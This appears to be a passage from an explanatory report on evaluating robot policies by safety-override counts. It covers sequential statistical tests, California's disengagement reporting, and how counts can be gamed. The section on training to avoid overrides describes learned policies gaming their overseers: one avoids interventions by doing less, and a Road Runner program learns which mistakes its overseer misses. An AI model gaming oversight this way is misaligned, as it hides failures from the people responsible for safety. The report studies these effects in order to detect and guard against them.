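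On a towel-folding robot, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts and another in 92%. STEP would have needed 19 attempts per policy with a maximum of 50, and 23 with a maximum of 500, so allowing for a much longer trial added only four attempts per policy. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts, neither STEP nor the other sequential tests were conclusive. In a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, STEP needed 225 attempts per policy, compared with 329 and 417 for two older sequential tests. This case is the most like the hospital's because the events are rare in both.

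STEP works with any result that has two outcomes, so the hospital could count a delivery as a success if it had no safety override. This discards repeats within a delivery. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, remove the restriction with N-SCORE, a test that accepts any score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of the evidence that B is better, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of attempts:

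new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ × (B's score − A's score)]

The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1 and works like the size of a bet. The program may adjust it using only earlier results. If B is not better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5%. The hospital can therefore check the evidence as often as it likes and stop as soon as it reaches 40. A second test would check whether A is better.

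Suppose each override in the trial fell in a different pair, a delivery scores 1 without an override and 0 with one, and ξ stays at 0.5. Each of A's 12 overrides multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each of B's 4 halves it. After ten hours the evidence is 1.5¹² × 0.5⁴ = 8.1, short of the 40 needed. If overrides continued at three to one, it would reach 40 after about 28 of them, or nearly 18 hours. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because 0.5 is the best constant bet for a ratio of 3 and the hospital wouldn't know the ratio in advance. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer attempts than tests with a fixed number of attempts.

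Both tests assume that the attempts are independent, so clusters can make their results misleading too. With N-SCORE, the hospital could instead score each session by the share of deliveries without a safety override under each policy. Whoever checks the running evidence should also keep it from the supervisor.

Comparing more than two policies again creates repeated chances of error. Five policies make ten pairs, so splitting a 5% risk of a false ranking equally leaves 0.5% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs once the test has settled that pair. It also chooses which policy to run next, and can use simulator results to decide which pairs should start with a larger share. If the simulator is wrong, the trial may take longer, but the bound on the risk of a false ranking still holds. In the paper's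 experiments, this method reduced the number of attempts on real robots by up to half compared with other statistically rigorous methods.

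## What happens when override counts become a target

A sequential test guards against lucky results, but not against people who gain by keeping the count low. If Policy A's supplier learns that the hospital will buy whichever policy needs fewer overrides, it can improve the policy or, more easily, change what the hospital counts. Self-driving car companies in California had a similar incentive for about a decade, because the state published their override counts and the press ranked the companies by them.

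### California's disengagement reports

In 2012, California passed a law allowing companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. In 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a driver at the wheel, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Every company with a testing permit had to report its autonomous miles and disengagements each year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. The second kind of disengagement is close to the definition of a safety override.

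Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements. For 2019, Claims Journal reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise and about 118 for Apple, up from only one the year before. In *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, Crowe (2021) reported 29,944.69 for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise for 2020.

These two companies led the rankings and still objected to them. Waymo said that the figures did not distinguish its performance from anyone else's. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Critics pointed to several differences between companies:

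- **Routes.** Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and others also used suburbs and freeways. Drivers usually intervene less on freeways and in less populated areas.
- **Rules for stepping in.** Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive wanted policymakers to specify when a safety driver should take control.
- **Definitions.** According to The Robot Report, each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement.

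Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, said that judging a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because its drivers may hesitate to switch the system on at a difficult moment. The DMV said that the disengagement reports were not for comparing companies.

A report of no disengagements can be weak evidence of safety when the distance driven is short. For 2019, Tesla reported one autonomous journey of 12 miles with no disengagements. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital's third policy, this rules out only rates above about one disengagement every four miles.

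There was also a good case for the reports. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, and MarkLines' *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* described them as limited but the main public data on how the companies were doing. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no such disclosure. California also made companies describe the circumstances of each disengagement, such as weather and traffic. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in self-driving vehicles, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others disingenuous, because the companies did not explain their own disengagements adequately.

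### The last report

The last report covered December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in that period, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). That was about twice the 4.5 million of the year before, which appears in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Nearly half of the 9 million miles were driverless. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* took these company figures from the official data:

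| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Waymo had about three times as many disengagements per mile as Zoox, the same ratio as between Policies A and B. With this many events, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Zoox could have had fewer disengagements because it drove more safely, drove on easier streets or defined a disengagement more narrowly, and a longer test under the same conditions would not show which.

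Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the figures to criticise Nuro, whose average had dropped from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year. Comparing a company with its own past is usually fairer than comparing it with a rival, since more of the conditions stay the same. But Nuro drove a quarter fewer miles than the year before, and the totals don't show whether it had moved to harder streets.

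The reports also left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. A company could therefore do its hardest testing where it would not be counted. Its most mature driving also dropped out of the count once the company began carrying paying passengers.

### The rules of April 28, 2026

California abolished the disengagement reports on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no "meaningful safety insights". It also says the old rule covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode, although the rule mentioned only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the regulator's description didn't match its own rule, companies probably interpreted the rule differently too.

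California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead, monthly during testing and quarterly in commercial service:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| System failures | Yes | No | If a human must be ready to take over |
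| Immobilised vehicles | No | Yes | If the car needs no human ready to take over |

Companies must now report collisions outside testing too, which the old state rules did not require. They must also pass on any notice from a police officer who believes one of their cars broke a traffic law.

Hard braking is defined by physical thresholds: the car must slow by at least 3 m/s, with a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The California State Assembly links this measure to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. No supervisor has to judge whether the braking was dangerous, so a tolerant driver can't lower the count. The hospital's robot would need different thresholds, because it moves at 1.5 m/s and can't slow by 3 m/s.

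During testing, companies must still report when a driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance stops the automated system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report precautionary or routine takeovers.

This change removes many irrelevant events, but it may also remove safety overrides. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are working normally, but its policy fails to give way to a cyclist and the driver takes over. The old rule covered this takeover because safety required it. Under the new rule, the company could argue that a bad decision by a working system is not a system failure. The hard-braking report applies only in autonomous mode, so it would apparently miss the driver's emergency stop too. Bad decisions like this one are a large part of what safety overrides measure for a learned policy.

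The new counts may become targets too. The rules that the California DMV adopted require a company applying to test without a driver to submit the previous year's system failures, collisions and hard-braking events. Braking hard less often would reduce the hard-braking count, but it could increase collisions, so a regulator has to consider the two counts together.

### Why a controlled comparison can still work

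A published override rate depends on more than the policy:

override rate = approaches to danger per hour × share the supervisor acts on × share the log counts

How often a robot approaches danger depends on both its policy and where it works. Suppose two hospitals use Policy A. At the first, the robot approaches danger 1.2 times an hour, the supervisor takes over in 90% of these cases, and the log counts every takeover. The second hospital has wider corridors, a more tolerant supervisor and a narrower definition of an override.

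| | Approaches per hour | Supervisor acts on | Log counts | Overrides per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, first hospital | 1.2 | 90% | 100% | 1.08 |
| Policy B, first hospital | 0.4 | 90% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Policy A, second hospital | 0.6 | 70% | 80% | 0.34 |

The second hospital uses Policy A, which approaches danger three times as often as Policy B in the same corridors. Yet someone comparing the published rates would conclude that the second hospital's robot is slightly safer than the first hospital's robot under Policy B. Within the first hospital, the supervisor's 90% and the log's 100% apply to both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio, and A's rate is correctly three times B's.

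California's companies did not share such conditions. The hospital creates them by pairing deliveries, using the same supervisors and fixing the definitions beforehand. The conditions cancel out of the ratio only if they are the same for both policies, which is why B's alarming but harmless pauses were a problem earlier. The ratio also applies only to corridors like those in the trial. In a building without stairs, the difference between A and B might be smaller or reversed.

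A supplier who can influence the trial can undo this control. The hospital should therefore choose the routes, employ the supervisors and classify the takeovers itself.

### How a count falls without a gain in safety

Most ways of lowering the count artificially leave a trace elsewhere in the log.

| What changes | Why the count falls | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Easier routes | The robot meets fewer hazards | Fewer hazards per hour, but the same number of overrides per hazard |
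| More tolerant supervisors | They step in late or not at all | Takeovers closer to the hazard, and more missed overrides and incidents |
| Relabelling | Safety overrides move to another class | The total number of takeovers stays the same |
| Timid behaviour | The robot avoids difficult parts of the task | Fewer deliveries, more time standing still and more requests for help |
| Switching the policy off early | A person drives past the hazard | Less of the route under the policy's control, especially near hazards |

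Relabelling is the easiest way to lower the count. If reviewers called 8 of A's 12 overrides precautionary, A's count would fall to 4, the same as B's, without any change in the robot's behaviour. The hospital would notice that the total was still 12 and that most of the overrides were now classed as precautionary, a label that depends on judging how the supervisor felt. It could then ask someone who does not know which policy was running to reclassify the videos.

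More tolerant supervision is harder to spot because it produces fewer entries in the log. One useful sign is how close the robot gets to a hazard before the supervisor takes over. If the supervisor used to take control when the robot was 2.5 m from the stairs and now usually waits until it is 1.5 m away, a lower count probably reflects the supervisor's greater tolerance. Searching the log for missed overrides or staging a few failures can confirm this.

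Timid behaviour can reduce overrides by making a robot safer. A slower robot can stop in a shorter distance, so it is safer near the stairs. But it also takes longer to make deliveries, and a robot that stands still delivers nothing. The hospital has to decide how many deliveries it would give up for fewer overrides, and it can't do that from the override count alone.

The last row is Urmson's odd incentive. If the supervisor steers the robot past every staircase and then switches the policy on, the policy accumulates hours without facing the hazard. A low share of autonomous driving can also have an innocent explanation, so where the human drove matters more than how far. In 2019, for example, only 13,429 of Aurora's 39,729 test miles on public roads were fully autonomous, while the company was shifting its testing to simulation.

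### Training a policy to avoid overrides

Training can exploit the override count without anyone intending it to. A developer might subtract a point for every override and train the policy to lose as few points as possible. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this approach in simulations where the supervisor could only press an emergency stop.

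In one test, the policy had to land a small spacecraft, and the supervisor intervened whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An existing method called RLIF, which trains the policy only to avoid interventions, reduced them. But the policy avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, so its success rate collapsed.

Whether such training works depends on how much information the interventions provide about the task. In most of the tests, the simulated expert intervened when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is low, a policy can avoid interventions only by doing the task almost perfectly, but if it is high, many policies can avoid them, including useless ones.

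The hospital tells its supervisor to step in only near danger and to ignore slow or awkward driving. This makes the override count a better measure of safety, but it makes the overrides less useful for training, because they contain little information about how to deliver a parcel.

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose also penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour:

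training score = −(interventions) − ω × (difference from the starting policy)

The starting policy usually comes from demonstrations, so it contains some information about the task, and ω sets how strongly training preserves that information. With this method, the spacecraft learned to land. Performance stayed near its best over a ten- to hundredfold range of ω, so developers don't need to tune it precisely. The method fails if the starting policy contains no information beyond the interventions. When the researchers built such a policy, with a success rate of nearly 50%, further training hardly changed it. All the supervisors were programs, so these results don't show how well the method works with human supervisors.

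The size of the penalty matters too. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained robots under an automatic safety program that stops the robot unless it can verify that the robot could still stop safely after its next movement. In a simulated navigation task, subtracting 0.01 points for each intervention did not change how often the program intervened. Subtracting 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions above all else, and its performance dropped sharply.

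Checking each proposed action before the robot began it gave better results. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the program either tried random alternatives until one passed the check or aimed for a safe point near the original target. On a simulated arm working beside a person, emergency interventions fell from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. The random alternatives did not reduce performance, while aiming for a nearby point reduced it slightly. In the navigation tasks, aiming for a nearby point worked much better than random alternatives but again slightly reduced performance.

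The benefit of this tenfold reduction was smoother movement with fewer sudden stops. It did not make the arm safer, because the safety program already guaranteed that the arm would avoid collisions with the person. The count leaves out actions that the program replaced in advance, so the policy may still have been proposing risky movements. A hospital using such a program should log the replaced actions separately, because a policy that needs constant correction could otherwise appear to need none.

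If a developer trains on overrides, the final count should come from new deliveries with a fixed policy and, ideally, a supervisor who took no part in the training. The policy may have learned which mistakes the training supervisor misses, as the program playing Road Runner did with its automatic overseer.

### After the supervisor leaves

When nobody supervises a robot, its override count is zero by definition. For driverless cars, California instead counts collisions, immobilised vehicles and, during testing, hard braking, and divides these counts by the miles driven.

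A robot that stops safely can still cause harm by being in the way. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such stops only through social media and the news.

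The new definition of an immobilisation may still miss many of these stops. A stop counts only if the car is in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have qualified. Advice from a remote assistant doesn't count as driving, because the car stays in control. A company could therefore report fewer immobilisations by giving its cars more remote advice. The hospital should log every stop that blocks a corridor for more than two minutes and every request for remote help.

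The hospital should also keep measuring how close the robot comes to harm. The margin no longer includes a supervisor's one-second reaction time. If an automatic brake reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90 m to stop, and a program can record each time the robot is closer than that to the stairs and still heading for them. Each automatic emergency stop resembles an override by a supervisor whose threshold never changes. But the brake can respond only to hazards its sensors detect, so the hospital still has to record collisions and investigate complaints from staff and patients.

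Counting collisions alone would take too long with a small fleet. Even if none occurred, five robots would have to work 16 hours a day for just over a year before the hospital could rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one harmful collision in 10,000 hours. The hospital should therefore start recording the automatic measures while the supervisor is still present. If emergency stops and close approaches are also more frequent under Policy A than under Policy B, they are more likely to be a useful substitute once there are no overrides to count.

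## Reporting override counts and accuracy together

After the trial, the hospital has an agreement score, a success rate and an override count for each policy. Someone who sees only one of these may choose the wrong policy, so the report should show all three side by side. Gao and colleagues recommend that measures other than task success keep "their own units and denominators", because they measure different things.

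### A report format

The hospital could use this format, shown here with invented results for A and B:

| Line | Policy A | Policy B | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | 99.5% | 95.0% | Readers can't see whether recorded data would have favoured the same policy |
| Deliveries: success without an override / success after one / failure | 86 / 10 / 4 | 84 / 3 / 13 | The policy gets credit for the supervisor's work, and a robot that does nothing looks safe |
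| Safety overrides and exposure | 12 in 10 hours | 4 in 10 hours | A long trial looks worse than a short one |
| Overrides per hour (95% interval) | 1.2 (0.62–2.10) | 0.4 (0.11–1.02) | Readers may mistake luck for a real difference |
| Necessary overrides | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | A nervous supervisor makes a policy look dangerous |
| Missed hazards found in the log | 1 | 0 | An inattentive supervisor makes a policy look safe |
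| Likely harm without the override | 9 falls on stairs, 3 bumps into people | 1 fall on stairs, 3 bumps into people | Four falls would look better than twelve light bumps |
| Supervisors | Two, who did not know which policy was running | Same | Readers can't tell whether the policy or the person caused a difference |
| Rule for stepping in | At full speed at the 2.25 m tape, or not expected to stop for a person | Same | Nobody can repeat the count |
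| Merging gap | 5 seconds (14 overrides unmerged) | 5 seconds (4 unmerged) | A long gap can hide repeated mistakes |

The report should note anything the hospital did not measure. If nobody searched the log for missed hazards, for example, readers could take a blank line to mean there were none. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a similar "deployment-evidence card" for robotics papers. It includes the success rate without interventions and the intervention rate, and authors write "not measured" where that applies.

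The exposure line should state whether the clock kept running during overrides. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) compared two rules for when a practising robot arm should ask for help. They stopped the clock while a person was helping, so that both rules got the same amount of robot time. They left out three earlier sessions that lacked this pause. They also dropped two attempts shorter than two seconds, and disclosed that they had chosen that limit after seeing those attempts. The hospital should list its exclusions in the same way.

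A short description of each override would make the line on likely harm more useful, because someone who knows that a robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online, gave them results from published robot tests, and asked whether they would want the robot to do each task in their home. Success rates made participants feel more informed than descriptions of failures did, but participants also valued the descriptions highly. Robotics papers seldom include such descriptions.

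### Successes with and without help

A supervisor can rescue a delivery that would otherwise have failed, so a single success rate mixes the policy's work with the supervisor's. Suppose each safety override fell in a different delivery and the supervisors gave no other help. The 100 deliveries under each policy then divide as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without an override | 86 | 84 |
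| Success after an override | 10 | 3 |
| Failure | 4 | 13 |
| Success rate, counting rescued deliveries | 96% | 87% |
| Success rate without help | 86% | 84% |
| Deliveries without an override, successful or not | 88 | 96 |

If the hospital counts every parcel that arrives, policy A leads by nine points, but seven of those points come from deliveries a supervisor rescued. Without them, A leads by only two. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the uncertainty of a success rate after 100 attempts at up to ten points either way. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy. The same calculation gives about 5,000 attempts per policy for distinguishing 84% from 86%.

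B is eight points ahead in the last row, but that row includes 12 deliveries in which B needed no override and still failed, perhaps because it ran out of time.

Human help also reversed the ranking of two training methods in an experiment. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated arm to thread a ring over a cylinder, using several methods that let the robot ask for help. An arm trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts alone and 17 of 20 with help. An arm trained with LazyDAgger succeeded in 48 of 100 alone and 11 of 20 with help. In their successful attempts, the SafeDAgger arm got help 4.0 times on average and the LazyDAgger arm 1.7 times, so the SafeDAgger arm's higher score with help probably reflects how much of the work a person did. *HiFun* (2026) tracks the intervention rate to see whether the robot is becoming autonomous, because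 every successful human correction in its training runs completes the task.

The hospital needs rules for borderline cases. *DiMuRe* (2026) counts a run that ends in a safety stop as unsuccessful, even if the objects end up in the right place. *LEAF* (2026) separates clean successes from runs in which the robot makes a mistake and repairs it. In the hospital's split, a delivery in which the robot heads for the stairs and turns away by itself still counts as a success without an override. If the robot came too close to the stairs before turning, the delivery should also count as a missed hazard.

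Each run should be judged first on whether the robot did harm, and only then on whether it finished the task. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) classify each run as harm, safe success or safe incomplete, and carrying a knife over someone's hand counts as harm whether or not the robot finishes the task. Likewise, a delivery in which the hospital's robot hits someone is a failure even if the parcel arrives. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested six general-purpose AI models as robot planners and found harm rates from 9% to 77%. They report the safe success rate beside the harm rate so that readers can see whether a safety measure reduces harm only by making the robot do less.

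### A summary paragraph

Many readers will look only at the summary, so it has to include the uncomfortable figures. For A and B it could read:

> Each policy made 100 deliveries in ten hours, on matched routes, with two supervisors who did not know which policy was running. Policy A completed 96 deliveries, 10 of them after a safety override. Policy B completed 87, 3 of them after a safety override. The supervisors made 12 safety overrides under A and 4 under B. Replays suggest that all 16 were necessary, and that 9 of A's and 1 of B's prevented a fall on the stairs. We also found one hazard under A that a supervisor had missed. B probably needs fewer overrides, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On recorded runs, A matched the expert on 99.5% of steps and B on 95.0%. These results do not show that either policy can work without a supervisor.

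### The Productivity-Reliability Plane

A chart can show two measures without combining them. The company Tommoro Robotics introduced one such chart, the Productivity-Reliability Plane, in *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper about its robot policy of the same name. The robot repeats a task for an hour, and each policy becomes a point with these coordinates:

tasks per hour = completed tasks ÷ hours of running

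mean time between interventions = running time ÷ number of interventions

A policy further to the right does more work, and one higher up runs longer without help. In the real-robot test, a humanoid took an object from a bin with each hand and dropped both into a box on a moving conveyor belt.

| Policy | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 seconds |
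| π0.5, standard training data | 19 | 46.1 seconds |
| π0.5, with the new kinds of training data | 79 | 94.6 seconds |

The new data consisted of unstructured play and long recordings of the task repeated without a reset. These data account for more than half of the gap in tasks per hour between Habilis-β and the standard version of π0.5.

An intervention on this chart is either an operator's decision to abort or a timeout, which means that the robot did not finish within the time limit. Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in its hour and had about 26 interventions. That makes 150 attempts and a success rate of 82.7%, the same rate the paper reports, so the interventions are the failed attempts. The vertical axis therefore measures reliability more than safety, because it counts a harmless timeout the same as an abort that stops the robot just before it hits someone.

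This definition would reverse the ranking of A and B. Every delivery that failed or needed help would count as an intervention, so A would have 14, or one every 43 minutes, and B would have 16, or one every 37.5 minutes. A would also complete 8.6 deliveries per hour without help, compared with 8.4 for B, so it would look better on both axes. If the vertical axis showed only safety overrides, B would be three times as high as A. The hospital can use the chart, but it should put safety overrides on that axis and list timeouts separately.

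Speed also affects the vertical axis. In simulation, training on sped-up demonstrations increased Habilis-β's output from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks per hour, but reduced the time between interventions from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The faster version's success rate per attempt was slightly higher, at 78.5% compared with 76.8%. The paper suggests that a robot that makes more attempts per hour also has more chances to fail.

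### Why one blended score misleads

A buyer may still ask for a single number. The hospital could subtract a penalty for each safety override from the number of completed deliveries:

score = completed deliveries − c × safety overrides

where c is the number of deliveries that the hospital would give up to avoid one override. The choice of c decides the winner:

| c | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
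|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 − 6 = 90 | 87 − 2 = 85 | A |
| 1 | 96 − 12 = 84 | 87 − 4 = 83 | A |
| 2 | 96 − 24 = 72 | 87 − 8 = 79 | B |

The policies tie when c is 1.125. If only deliveries without help count as completed, they tie when c is 0.25, so the definition of success can change which policy wins. The trial cannot determine c, because c is the weight the hospital gives to a near-fall compared with a late parcel.

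Some published scores have weights that are harder to notice. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) uses "throughput with regret", which averages these values over all attempts:

- a success scores 60 ÷ completion time in seconds
- a failure scores −60 ÷ time limit in seconds

With a limit of 10 seconds, a policy loses 6 points for each failure. A policy that always succeeds in 8 seconds scores 7.5. One that succeeds in 2.5 seconds on half its attempts and fails on the rest scores (24 − 6) ÷ 2 = 9, so it ranks higher. The formula also subtracts the same 6 points whether a failed attempt leaves the cup standing or crushes it.

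*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) shows that which policy ranks first on a real robot can depend on the score used. Four policies moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. GR00T came first on the share of items placed within 30 seconds and on average time per item. π0.5 came first on speed relative to a human, averaged over the four kinds of object, and ACT came first on the chance of beating a human's time. GR00T and π0.5 were too close to separate statistically, but ACT differed from both. It was very fast more often, yet slower on average.

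The operator could intervene only by triggering a safety stop, and did not know which policy was running. ACT had the fewest safety stops, about 3 in 151 episodes, while GR00T and π0.5 each had about 7 in 165. The paper's more detailed breakdown gives slightly different rates, but ACT is lowest there too. With so few stops, chance could explain the difference. ACT also dropped the largest share of items outside the workspace. A buyer would want to know both facts, but none of the four scores shows them.

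Ando argues that safety should be a gate instead of one term in an average. If the safety evidence falls short of a minimum, the robot does not go into service, however well it does the task. With a limit of 0.5 overrides per hour, A would fail at 1.2. B's estimate of 0.4 is under the limit, but its interval extends to 1.02, so the hospital would need a longer trial to be confident that B passes. Someone still has to choose the limit, but a gate makes that choice visible and prevents extra deliveries from offsetting extra danger.

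### Which measure should lead

The most useful measure depends on the decision.

**Choosing a training checkpoint.** Training produces a series of saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one. The main criterion should be how often each checkpoint succeeds without help. Telrandhe and Sharma found that action error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.30 between 20,000 and 70,000 training steps, which is normally a sign that a policy is getting worse. Over the same period, their arm went from approaching the cube without grasping it to completing the task unaided. They tested one policy in one fixed setting, but Cowling's results with a robot arm also showed that error can be a poor guide to success. Action error is still an easy way to discard checkpoints that are clearly broken. Overrides are too rare to rank the rest, since at the rates of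 A and B, comparing two checkpoints takes about 18 hours per checkpoint. But a checkpoint that repeatedly heads for the stairs should still be rejected, whatever its success rate.

**Permitting supervised use.** The report should first give the rate of necessary overrides and the share of dangerous approaches that supervisors miss. If the supervisor misses one dangerous approach in ten, the robot would enter a vulnerable state about once every eight hours under Policy A and once every 25 hours under Policy B. The success rate should come next, because it shows whether the robot does enough work to justify paying a supervisor to walk behind it.

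If the supervisor is removed, every necessary override becomes an entry into a vulnerable state. In a 16-hour day that would mean about 19 entries for A and six for B, so neither policy is ready to run unsupervised. The leading measure should be the upper end of the interval for necessary overrides, broken down by likely harm, along with evidence that automatic brakes work without a person present. A high success rate can't replace this evidence. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating task success or general reliability as direct evidence of safety. It also distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence. A proof that the robot can always brake before the stairs would be a formal guarantee only if its assumptions about the floor, the load and the sensors hold.

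### When the measures agree or disagree

Suppose the hospital already uses one policy and is considering a replacement. It can compare success without help and safety overrides per hour:

| New policy's success | New policy's overrides | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Fewer | Adopt it under supervision, after checking that missed hazards have not increased |
| Higher | More | Keep the old policy near hazards. Find out where the new one needs overrides and retrain it there, or use it only on routes without those hazards |
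| Lower | Fewer | Compare overrides per hazard to see whether the robot is safer or just does less. If it is safer, decide whether the extra failures are acceptable |
| Lower | More | Reject it, and keep the overrides as training data |

If one measure shows no clear difference between policies, the developer should use the other to choose. Action agreement should not outweigh either measure, but it can help diagnose problems. A policy with high agreement and many overrides probably makes its mistakes at a few critical steps, which the developer can look for.

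For a hospital that now uses A and is considering B, the two policies succeed without help almost equally often, so B's lower override rate favours switching. The evidence for a difference in overrides is still weak, so the hospital should extend the trial if it can. If it has to choose today, B is the better choice, because its extra failures are mostly late parcels, while A's extra overrides are mostly near-falls on the stairs. This reasoning would not hold if the parcels contained urgent medicines, because a late delivery could then harm a patient.
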